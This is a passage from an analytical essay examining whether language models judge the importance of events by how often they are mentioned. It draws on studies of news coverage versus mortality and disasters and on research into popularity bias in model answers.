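The problem can be worse than the table suggests, because pooling many writers reduces only the errors they make independently. If 100 writers misjudge an event independently, the error in their average is about a tenth of a typical individual error. But averaging does not reduce a preference that all 100 share, such as one for writing about volcanoes rather than famines.

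Frequency is also a weaker guide to importance among the leading candidates than among events in general, because events that could plausibly count as the year's most important differ less in importance than a random sample does. If the variance of importance falls to a quarter of its value while everything else stays the same, the second row of the table becomes the third. A model that relied on frequency alone could therefore rank a war above a village fête and still order the top ten events badly.

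Finally, the other factors that affect frequency may be negatively correlated with importance. Deaths that happen every day are not news, so the deadliest causes could get the least coverage per death. If coverage per death fell tenfold with every tenfold increase in deaths, every cause would get the same number of mentions, and the number of mentions would contain no information about deaths.

### Coverage compared with deaths

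Causes of death come close to that extreme. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared American deaths in 2023 with that year's articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. It covered the 12 leading causes of death, plus homicide, drug overdoses and terrorism. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths and got 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism together got more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

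The figure for terrorism needs some care because the analysis counted 16 deaths, all in the United States, but the articles included those about terrorism in conflicts. Acisu (2025) explains this in *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, a note on the method. The overall pattern does not depend on that figure. Acisu counted only articles that used the relevant terms more than once, to exclude passing mentions, and got similar results from a collection of more than 200 American news sources.

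The three outlets also differed from one another much less than any of them differed from the death statistics, despite their different politics. Pooling the judgments of more newsrooms in a frequency count would therefore do little to correct a preference that all of them share.

Coverage hardly follows changes in deaths over time either. Isch's *Death in the news* describes a study that compared monthly deaths from 14 risks in the United States with articles in major newspapers from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. When deaths from a risk rose or fell, coverage tended to move with them, but changes in deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

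Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic described this mismatch in a 1979 study. According to a passage from the study quoted on the website *Charting Death*, newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and the homicide articles were more than twice as long. The passage also states that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides. That number looks too high, because the national rates that Slovic and other colleagues had published a year earlier give a ratio of about 92.

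Those rates come from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues studied what people believe about causes of death. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes and asked which cause in each pair was more likely to kill someone in the United States. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents killed about 25 times as many people as strokes.

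Critics of frequency like to cite these results, but the same experiment also gives its defenders some support. Both groups could generally pick the more common cause when it was at least twice as common as the other, though there were exceptions. Only 42% of the students, for example, knew that asthma killed more people than tornadoes, although it killed about 20 times as many. The participants got most of the large differences right despite years of news that dwelt on homicides and disasters. But they also had other sources of knowledge, such as the deaths of people they knew, so their success does not show that the coverage itself was a good guide.

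### Coverage of disasters

Natural disasters are a fairer test in one respect, because each is a separate event with a date, like the events a model might list for a year. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied 5,212 disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They searched summaries of the evening news on four American television networks, from two days before each disaster to 40 days after, for its country and type. The networks covered about one disaster in ten.

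A disaster that killed ten times as many people was about ten percentage points more likely to appear on the news, but the type and place of the disaster mattered more. The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters and fewer than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. After adjusting for deaths, people affected, country and date, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage would have to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. A disaster in Africa would need 45 times as many deaths as one in Europe.

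The larger of those numbers is high partly because television favors some types of disaster over others, and partly because the death toll has so little influence on coverage. A tenfold increase in deaths adds only about ten percentage points to the chance of coverage, so a 30-point gap between two types of disaster is equivalent to a thousandfold difference in deaths. The number does not mean that networks ignored a famine until it had killed tens of thousands.

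Eisensee and Strömberg also measured how competing news affects coverage of disasters, an effect that has almost nothing to do with how important the disasters are. In May 1999, a storm in India killed 278 people on the day that a student shot and wounded six classmates near Atlanta. The American networks covered the shooting and not the storm. A year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250. Across the whole sample, a disaster during the Olympic Games was about five percentage points less likely to make the news, which is a large effect because only one in ten disasters did.

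The evidence so far concerns American television, but a corpus draws on writers from many countries. In *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied over 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. For each of 3,769 disasters, they measured how much coverage of the affected country increased in other countries' news sources over the next three days. Coverage rose by an average of 7.4% after an earthquake, 2.1% after a wildfire and 1.3% after a storm. They found no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

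The number of deaths was one of the strongest predictors of the increase, and coverage rose substantially once a disaster had killed more than 20 people. But deaths, duration and type of disaster together explained only about 12% of the variation. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, near the bottom of the table above. Some of the unexplained variation must come from the method, because the articles had to mention the country but not the disaster. Adding measures of the ties between countries raised the share explained to about 19%.

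Those ties partly cancel out across countries. According to Fetzer and Garg's model, a storm that killed 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage in Germany as one that killed 43 in Italy. In India, a storm that killed 100 people in Italy would get as much as one that killed 45 in Bangladesh. A corpus with equal amounts of German and Indian news would therefore cover Bangladesh and Italy more evenly than German or Indian news alone, but a mostly English corpus would not benefit much. Pooling news from different countries would not remove the preference for earthquakes over floods, because that preference appeared in countries all over the world.

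Frequency is therefore a better guide to importance when comparing events of the same kind than events of different kinds. If A and B were both earthquakes in similar countries, a large gap in coverage would be some evidence of a gap in deaths. If A were a drought and B a volcanic eruption, the same gap in coverage would be almost no evidence of one.

A defender can object that news is only part of the training text. Medical textbooks and encyclopedias are unlikely to favor homicide over heart disease, and none of these studies counted them. That is a good reason not to treat the news figures as estimates for a whole corpus. But the emphasis on dramatic deaths extends beyond journalism. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2024) compared film deaths listed in a fan-made database with US deaths from suicide and the ten leading causes. Suicide and accidents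 made up a larger share of deaths on screen than in life, and the other causes a smaller share.

### Attention as a kind of importance

Another reply is that death counts are the wrong standard for judging news coverage. The news exists to report what is unusual, as UnHerd's *In praise of media scare stories* (2019) argues, so it will never resemble mortality statistics. Our World in Data accepts part of this and says that coverage should not match deaths exactly. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and a newspaper that reported this each morning would soon lose its readers. Arguably, what people choose to read and talk about is also what matters to them, in one legitimate sense.

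Frequency is a fair guide to importance when the question is about attention. If a user asks which events they need to know about to follow other people's conversations, for example, frequency is close to a direct measure of what they want. Even then, frequency measures writers' attention, and page views, which tend to rise with exposure, are a better measure of readers' attention.

The view also has some force for questions about historical influence, because attention itself has effects. Eisensee and Strömberg used the Olympics and other competing news to estimate how coverage affects American disaster relief. For disasters that the networks would cover only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error. Among disasters in general, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points. A historian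 studying which disasters changed American policy therefore has a reason to look at coverage as well as deaths.

This defense of frequency fails when the question is about harm or need. The 1999 storm in India killed slightly more people than the one a year earlier, and its victims got no American relief. Someone who asks a model for the year's worst disasters before deciding where to donate needs to know how many people died and how many still need help. A list ordered by coverage would steer donations toward victims who were already more likely to have received aid.

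## The view that models know better but answer by familiarity

On the third view, a model may know how many people each of two disasters killed but fail to use those numbers when it answers, because it tends to choose the more familiar name.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, put this idea into a formula. When a model chooses among several options, the probability of option $i$ is

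$$p_i \propto \pi_i\,\phi_i.$$

The term $\phi_i$ is the model's belief that the option is right, apart from its fame. The term $\pi_i$ is the *popularity prior*, which is larger for better-known options. Suppose familiarity favors event B over event A by 3 to 1. If a user asks which event killed more people, and the stored death tolls favor A by 50 to 1, the model chooses A with odds of about 17 to 1. If the death tolls have only a weak influence, favoring A by 2 to 1, the model chooses B with odds of 3 to 2, although it has stored the correct numbers. If the user asks which event was more "major", and only familiarity favors either one, the model chooses B with odds of 3 to 1.

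The formula describes a pattern of answers and does not show that a model computes two separate quantities. Some evidence suggests, however, that models carry a signal of familiarity and that it affects their answers. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, studied the internal activations of twelve models just before they answered questions about 1,440 Polish people, places and other subjects, and about invented ones. In all four model families, a simple statistical program could use the activations to tell real names from invented ones. Only one model, Gemma-4-12B, spontaneously declined to answer some questions. Shifting its activations along the direction that encodes familiarity raised its refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and shifting them the other way cut its refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero.

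This signal was only loosely related to fame. Its rank correlation with page views was between 0.28 and 0.57 in two model families adapted to Polish, and at most 0.11 in the other two families. A signal that mainly separates known names from unknown ones would do little to make a model favor B over A if it knows both.

### Facts that a model stores but does not recall

Older studies of rare facts counted wrong answers, so they could not distinguish facts a model had never learned from facts it had learned but could not retrieve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they left out the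 passage and asked four questions, two of which reversed the order of the fact. A model passed only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

By this measure, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Fame mattered much more for recall than for storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most viewed pages and 63.3% of those from the least viewed. The passages may have helped the models guess some facts they had not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out anything guessable.

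Most of the models did worse on reversed questions than on ordinary ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, but did about as well or better when they could pick it from a list. A request for the year's major events supplies no names, so a model has to produce them itself. It could leave A out and still rank A highly if the user mentioned it.

### Choices that contradict the model's own numbers

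In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether models contradict facts they can recall, as opposed to failing to recall them. They asked models to compare two things and separately asked for the facts about each. The comparisons covered ten numerical attributes, including river length, city population, stadium capacity and chili pepper hotness. For most attributes, they used about 1,000 of the examples with the most page views.

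Ten open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters answered questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. Each pair appeared in twelve prompts, six about which value was larger and six about which was smaller, and each wording appeared with the names in both orders. In separate prompts, the models gave the number for each item, such as the length of the Nile.

The models ordered pairs correctly substantially more often through the numbers they gave than through their direct choices. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave better numbers than some much larger models but still made worse choices, so a lack of knowledge does not explain their errors.

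The method probably makes this gap look somewhat larger than it is. For each item, Lehmann and colleagues used only the most confident of three numerical answers, while they counted all twelve comparisons. If an answer contained several numbers, their software took the one closest to the truth. They did this because models sometimes mentioned a year or gave a value in more than one unit, but it can only make the numerical answers look more accurate.

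A model that picks the more famous of two rivers as the longer one might do so because that river is famous or because it knows that river is longer. These reasons often lead to the same choice, since the more popular item had the larger value in 68% of country pairs and 61% of river pairs. The main exception was atomic number, where the more popular element had the larger value in only 24% of pairs, because familiar elements such as hydrogen and carbon have low atomic numbers.

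To separate the reasons, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four things about the item with the larger value in each comparison:

- whether it was the more popular of the two;
- whether its name came first in the prompt;
- whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest" or "biggest", according to a published set of word vectors, which serves as a rough measure of how often words occur together;
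- whether the model's own numbers put it ahead.

These four yes-or-no answers have 16 possible combinations. For each model and prompt wording, the researchers found the rarest combination and drew the same number of comparisons from each of the others. In the resulting *balanced subset*, popularity points to the right answer exactly half the time, and it does so equally often whether the model's numbers are right or wrong. The same holds for every other pair of cues. The researchers then measured the effect of each cue by a risk ratio,

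$$\mathrm{RR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{the cue points to the right answer})}{\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{the cue points to the wrong answer})}.$$

The ratio for popularity was about 1.1 to 1.25, and above 1 at every model size. At a ratio of 1.2, a model that was right 50% of the time when the less popular item had the larger value would be right 60% of the time when the more popular item did. Of the three surface cues, order had the largest effect, with a ratio of almost 2 for Qwen3-1.7B, and word association had the smallest, at about 1.05 to 1.15. The ratio for the model's own numbers rose to about 1.5 in the largest models.

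Fame therefore has a modest effect on these choices. The ratio does not measure how often fame overrides correct knowledge, because the model's own numbers are wrong in half of the balanced subset. The subset can also be small, with only 90 of 4,704 country comparisons kept for Qwen3-32B. Balancing cannot rule out causes that the researchers did not measure. They calculate that an unmeasured factor could explain the effects of popularity and word association even if it had only a fairly weak link to both the cue and accuracy, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.6.

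Another analysis comes closer to supporting the claim that models know better. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to predict each choice from popularity, word association and any preference for the first or second name. For the smallest language models, these surface cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. When a choice agreed with the surface cues and contradicted the numbers, it was usually wrong. Because there were only two options, the numbers were usually right in these cases, so the model chose against a correct answer it could have worked out. However, order was the strongest cue, so many of these errors probably reflect a preference for a position in the prompt, not for famous names.

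Some of the contradictions may come from errors in comparing numbers rather than from any of these cues. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied how models compare quantities with units, such as 900 grams and 2 kilograms. The models' preferences depended more on the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units than on the actual amounts. The comparisons by Lehmann and colleagues required no unit conversion, but a model that has trouble comparing two quantities given in the prompt may also have trouble comparing two that it has to recall.

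### Famous wrong answers

Lehmann and colleagues had to take the fame of rivers and cities as they found it. Abdallah and colleagues instead varied the fame of the wrong answers on offer. Their benchmark, PopMCQ, has 12,210 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, drawn from four existing sets of factual questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers scored the fame of each one by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024. They then made six versions of every question, five of which have the same correct answer. These are the average accuracies of 22 open models, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters:

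| Version | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Chosen at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most famous, all more famous than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | Three of descending fame, all more famous than the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | One very famous, two moderately famous | 40.1% |
| Reverse control | All less famous than the right answer | 43.3% |
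| None of the above | One very famous, two obscure; "None of the above" is right | 14.5% |

If models were strongly biased toward famous options, accuracy should have fallen sharply in the popular trap and risen in the reverse control. On average, it barely changed. The low score in the last version could mean that models tend to choose names over "None of the above", whether famous or not.

The paper's headline figures give a different impression. The abstract reports that models in the popular trap choose popular but wrong answers 66% of the time, and the conclusion adds a correlation of −0.89 between being right and the fame of the chosen option. Both figures come from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one of the four sets, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. More importantly, every wrong option in the popular trap is more famous than the right one, so a wrong answer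 is always a more famous option, even if the model is guessing.

A short calculation shows how much of the correlation this design produces. Take a model that answers a fraction $p$ of the questions correctly and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. If the right options are less famous than the wrong ones across the whole set, and no two have the same fame, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = -\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

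The 22 models were right on about 37% of the MuSiQue questions in this version. At that accuracy, a model with no preference for fame would get a correlation of −0.84, close to the reported average of −0.86. The correlation turns positive in the reverse control for the same reason, since the right answer there is meant to be the most famous option.

The 66% figure is the share of questions on which DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose one of the two most famous options. It was wrong on 69% of the questions, so about 96% of its errors fell on those two options, compared with 67% if it had spread them evenly over the three wrong options. For Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-4, the share of errors on those two options was also between 94% and 96%. These high shares could reflect a real preference for the most famous names, but the similarity across models may mean that many of the wrong options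 tied for the top score.

Accuracy is more informative because the design does not determine whether it rises or falls. On MuSiQue it changed as follows:

| Model | Baseline | Popular trap | Reverse control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
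| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

None of the four smaller models lost more than a tenth of a point of accuracy when the wrong options were famous, and Gemma-2-9B did better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 6.4 and 7.4 points from the baseline, and with 874 questions, drops of that size are unlikely to be chance. The direct contest, which has a single very famous option, also lowered the accuracy of each of the four smaller models by between 3 and 6 points. These drops are the benchmark's best evidence that fame makes models more likely to choose a wrong answer.

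However, the wrong options differ in more than fame. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with little connection to the question may be easier to rule out than an obscure name that fits. On EntityQuestions, which makes up more than three quarters of the benchmark, 19 of the 22 models were more accurate in the popular trap than in the reverse control. Phi-2 was right 68% of the time in the trap and 42% in the control, so any pull toward famous names was weaker than whatever produced that gap.

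The reverse control is also less strict than its description suggests, because the researchers reused a question's baseline version if it had too few obscure wrong answers. This evidently happened on MuSiQue, where the options that models chose in the reverse control were on average slightly more famous than the right answers. That would be impossible if the right answer were always the most famous option.

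### Questions that a model can answer unaided

Flat accuracy could hide a mixture of effects, so the best test of this view would use only questions to which a model knows the answer. An appendix to the PopMCQ paper reports a partial version of this test. Five models first answered the MuSiQue questions without any options and got 35% right overall. In the popular trap, the same models got only about half of those correctly answered questions right, and in 99.8% of their errors they chose something more famous than the right answer.

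The 99.8% again follows from the design. The failure on half of the questions is more interesting, since the models had just shown that they could produce the answers. But the appendix doesn't give the models' accuracy on the same questions in the baseline or the reverse control, so it is impossible to tell whether the famous options or the multiple-choice format caused the errors. Gemma-2-9B was right on 33.5% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided and on 33.6% of all the questions. Knowing the answer made no difference to its accuracy, which suggests a problem with the format.

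Abdallah and colleagues also report that 29% of errors in the popular trap were on questions that the same model got right in the reverse control. They take this as direct confirmation that many of the errors do not come from a lack of knowledge. That may be so, but answers also changed in the opposite direction. On EntityQuestions, about 14% of answers were wrong in the trap and right in the control, and the published accuracies imply that about 21% were right in the trap and wrong in the control.

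Open-ended questions avoid some of these problems because a model can give any wrong answer, famous or obscure. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that about 40 to 70% of models' wrong answers to such questions were more famous than the right ones. For example, a model that does not know who directed a film may name a better-known director. Between 20% and 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the question's subject more often than the right answer did, as when a model names a film's producer instead of its director. These figures are consistent with a pull toward fame, but a far weaker one than 99.8% suggests. They also cover all wrong answers, including many from models that do not know the right one.

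### Model size and written reasoning

If the fault lies in how models choose, a larger model might choose better even with the same facts. Lehmann and colleagues found signs of this when they compared cases in which a model followed its own numbers with cases in which it followed surface cues. In the 32-billion-parameter models, the gap between the two stated numbers, measured on a logarithmic scale, was on average about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the model followed the numbers. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations. The larger models also tended to follow their numbers when the numbers were more accurate and varied less between wordings of the question.

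This is reasonable, because the more popular item was also the larger one more than half the time for eight of the ten attributes. Popularity, like recognition in people, is therefore some help when the numbers are close or uncertain. The death tolls of events A and B are far apart, so if this pattern holds, a large model asked which event was deadlier should rely on the tolls.

Other studies find that the advantage of famous subjects grows with model size. *ShadowBench* (2026), which tests whether models can retrieve information about subjects whose names the question conceals, found that models did better on popular subjects and that this gap was wider in larger models. The most advanced models showed the gap in every category. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studied cases in which a common fact and a rarer one share much of their wording, so a model may state the common one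 instead of the rarer one. The rate of such errors rose in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size and to the logarithm of how much more common the competing fact was.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A larger model can be better at weighing two numbers it has retrieved and still retrieve famous things more readily than obscure ones. PopMCQ does not settle the matter. Abdallah and colleagues conclude that bias persists at every size, because the correlation in the popular trap moved only from −0.895 to −0.845 as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. But the test's design keeps that correlation strongly negative across these models' whole range of accuracy. The drops for Claude and Gemini could mean that stronger models are more susceptible to fame, or just that models that often guess have less accuracy to lose.

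Written reasoning has a clearer effect. When Lehmann and colleagues let three Qwen3 models write up to 1,024 tokens before choosing, accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points, and agreement with the models' own numbers rose by nearly as much. In the balanced subset, the effect of popularity became negligible for the models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters but stayed about the same for the one with 1.7 billion.

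Reasoning also helps models recall facts they would otherwise miss. When Calderon and colleagues let Gemini 3 Pro reason first, the gap between its recall of popular and rare facts shrank from about 21 points to 12.5. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps even with simple questions that don't require several steps. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On one set of questions, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, apparently because each extra token gives the model more computation before it answers. Real reasoning helped more, and much of the extra benefit came from related facts the model wrote down while reasoning. If some of those facts were invented, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

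The written steps are not a reliable account of how the model decided. Lehmann and colleagues found that Qwen3 models often seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Some numbers also changed between prompts. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B gave the height of Mount Davis as 2,160 meters and that of Grand Colombier as 1,686 meters, which would make Grand Colombier the lower of the two. But when reasoning about which was lower, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 meters respectively, and correctly chose Mount Davis. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 meters.

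PopMCQ found that prompting four models to think through each option changed their accuracy in the popular trap by only −4.3 to +3.8 points, but the models may not have had a chance to reason. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and the researchers' standard method reads the model's choice of letter at that point. If they used it here, the models could not write any reasoning first. The accuracy of o1-mini, which does reason before answering, still fell from 70.1% in the baseline to 64.5% in the trap, a slightly smaller drop than those of Claude and Gemini.

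### Questions with a true answer

Every question in these two studies, such as which of two rivers is longer or who directed a film, has a true answer, so when a model picks the more famous option, its answer can be checked and is sometimes wrong. Neither study includes questions about importance, such as which river matters more. Lehmann and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to open questions, non-numerical attributes or rankings of more than two things, and a list of the year's major events involves all three.

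Familiarity might have more influence when a model lists major events, because a vague question gives the model less else to go on. But the model might instead apply what it has learned about which events writers call major. We can't determine which it does from the effect of popularity on comparisons of rivers and stadiums.

Both studies also measure fame by page views rather than mentions in training text. Abdallah and colleagues checked their measure against the probability each of the 22 models gave to a name on its own. The rank correlation averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85, so page views are a reasonable stand-in for what a model finds familiar. But they cannot show whether the preference comes from how often a name appeared in the training text or from something else that famous things share.

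## Whether training exposure or fame in the world sets the judgment

Famous things get more page views and more mentions in a model's training text. A model's preference for famous names could therefore come from repetition alone or from information about them in the text, such as how many records a singer has sold. To tell these apart, researchers have to count mentions in the text a particular model was trained on, and few developers publish their training text.

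### Mentions in OLMo's training text

OLMo's developers publish its training text. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used that text to compare exposure with page views and with the models' judgments of popularity. They studied OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which were trained on the same 7.4 trillion tokens. After a week of indexing, they could look up how often any name occurs in the text.

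They drew 5,000 entries at random from Wikidata for each of five types: people, locations, organizations, works of art and products. After GPT-4.1 removed ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States, they measured each entry's exposure by counting how often its name or an alias appeared. To save computation, they kept only the 200 entries with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most for each type, 2,000 in all. Comparing 400 entries per type in pairs took about 4.8 million prompts, while comparing all 5,000 per type would have taken about 750 million.

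They set three measures of popularity against exposure. One was the number of views of the entry's Wikipedia page from July 2015 to December 2024, when the training text ends. Another was a score from 0 to 1,000 that the model gave directly, averaged over three attempts. For the third, the model said which of two entries was more popular, and the researchers combined its answers with the Bradley–Terry model. This gives each entry $i$ a strength $s_i$, chosen so that the formula

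$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

fits the answers as well as possible. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking agreed with the ranking by exposure, as a rank correlation averaged over the five types.

| Measure | All entries | Least mentioned | Most mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
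| 7B model, pairwise | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, direct scores | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairwise | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that training statistics are the main influence on the models' judgments, which align more closely with training exposure than with Wikipedia popularity.

### Whether the conclusion follows

Every number in the table is a correlation with exposure. The conclusion also needs the correlation between the models' judgments and page views, which the paper does not give. The published figures say little about it. If $r_{JE}$ is the correlation of judgments with exposure and $r_{WE}$ that of page views with exposure, the missing correlation $r_{JW}$ must satisfy

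$$\left|\,r_{JW} - r_{JE}\,r_{WE}\,\right| \le \sqrt{(1-r_{JE}^2)(1-r_{WE}^2)}.$$

For people, exposure correlated at 0.837 with the 32B model's pairwise judgments and at 0.820 with page views. Given those two correlations, the one between the judgments and page views could be anything from 0.37 to just under 1, so the judgments might follow page views more closely than they follow exposure, or much less closely.

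Across all the entries, page views correlated with exposure slightly more strongly than three of the four sets of model judgments did. Only the 32B model's pairwise judgments had a stronger correlation, and this doesn't show that exposure caused them. If exposure, page views and judgments are all imperfect measures of fame and have no other connection, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with fame. Judgments would then correlate with exposure more strongly than page views do whenever they measured fame more accurately than page views do. That is quite possible, since page views cover the readers of a single website.

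A model must still have learned about fame from text, but text can convey fame by describing it as well as by repeating a name. A few articles about sold-out stadiums could be enough for a model to rate a singer as popular. The results are compatible with this, because Mozafari and colleagues did not change any mention counts or separate mentions that describe something as famous from those that don't.

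The way they chose entries also raises the overall correlations. Imagine a measure that perfectly separates the most mentioned entries from the least mentioned but orders each group at random. With $N$ entries, the variance of the ranks is about $N^2/12$. The average ranks of the two groups are each $N/4$ away from the overall average, which accounts for $N^2/16$ of that variance. The rank correlation is therefore

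$$\rho \approx \frac{N^2/16}{N^2/12} = 0.75.$$

A correlation of about 0.75 could therefore mean only that a measure separates things the text mentions constantly from things it hardly mentions. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), which did not choose its entries from those two extremes, found a rank correlation of 0.351 between page views and mentions. However, it counted mentions in only 200,000 Wikipedia articles, which makes its counts noisier.

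The correlations within each group are more informative, and in both groups the pairwise judgments agree with exposure better than page views do. Mozafari and colleagues infer from the least mentioned entries that frequency mainly determines how models judge rare things. But the 32B model's ranking of these entries has a correlation of only 0.308 with exposure, which means exposure accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ranking. For rare people the correlation was 0.137, barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200.

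Shared names may also bias this comparison toward exposure. The prompts gave the model a name without a description, and the exposure counts were also counts of names, whereas page views belong to one article. For example, a little-known potter called Michael Jordan would have few page views, but his name would have a very high count because of the basketball player, and a model would probably rate it as very popular. The model's judgment would then match exposure better than page views, even if the model had an accurate idea of how famous each man is. Removing ambiguous aliases doesn't help when the main name is ambiguous.

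Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) show in *LMEnt* how large such errors can be. They labeled names in English Wikipedia by what they refer to, separating Buffalo the city from the football team, for instance, and tested simpler searches against those labels. As a search for exact names returned more passages, the share about the right thing fell to 84%. For a search that ignored capitalization and included aliases, it fell to 27%. Mozafari and colleagues' filter should have prevented the worst of these errors, but they do not estimate how many remained.

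*LMEnt* also provides some support for their conclusion from another task. When Gottesman and colleagues tested models trained on this labeled text, the number of passages mentioning both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy better than page views did. Exposure therefore matters more than fame for recalling facts, and the same might be true for judging popularity.

The difference between the two OLMo models doesn't settle whether training exposure or fame in the world sets the judgment. Mozafari and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper preferences based on exposure, since the pairwise correlation rose from 0.737 to 0.795. But Abdallah and colleagues found that the probability a model assigns to a name also matches page views better in larger models. Larger models may just estimate fame more accurately, whatever the source of those estimates.

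The models had to judge which of two things was more popular, and frequent mention is good evidence of popularity, so relying on it would be a sensible way to answer. Even if exposure fully determined these judgments, they would not show that models mistake exposure for importance.

### Mentions of disease and actual rates

An earlier study did compare models with both their training text and the world. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia and Mamba, two families of models trained only on a public corpus called the Pile. For 89 diseases, they counted how often words for the disease appeared near words for each gender and each racial or ethnic group. They then ranked the groups by the probability the models gave to sentences stating, for example, that patients with a disease are usually Black. For 15 of the diseases, they also had official rates for groups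 in the United States.

The models' rankings had almost no correlation with the official rates. They usually agreed better with the counts, especially for gender, which suggests that these models reflected their training text more than the real world. But for race and ethnicity, the group a model ranked first often differed from the one mentioned most in the text. The models ranked Hispanic people second from last for nearly every disease, while Indigenous people held that place in the counts for 86 of the 89 diseases. On gender, larger models matched the counts less well than smaller ones, the reverse of the trend in OLMo.

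The comparison with official rates is also not entirely fair. Who patients "usually" are depends partly on the size of each group, but the official figures are rates per 10,000 people, which adjust for group size. White Americans could be the majority of patients with a disease even if Indigenous Americans were more likely to have it. A model that ranked White people first would then be correct about who patients usually are, but its answer would be scored as wrong. Group size also affects the corpus counts, since writers will mention a larger group more often even if they report every rate correctly. The counts also include irrelevant uses of words, such as "white" in "white blood cells". *Cross-Care* is stronger evidence that models can differ from both their corpora and the world than it is that exposure determines their answers.

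### What models recognize

The training text of most models is private, so researchers can't count how often it mentions a person or thing. They can still look for people and things with far less written about them than their achievements or number of users would suggest. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, did this with a measure called NameRank. They asked 36 models about each of 4,685 people, tools, papers and other named things, giving only the name and a short description, such as a job and field. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that the answering model could not have guessed or taken from the description. A name's score is the share of the 36 models that earned credit.

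Invented people and tools scored 0.02 or less, so bluffing rarely earns points. Differences between names explained 56% of the variation in the verdicts, and differences between models explained 9%. The scores measure recall, not judgments of importance.

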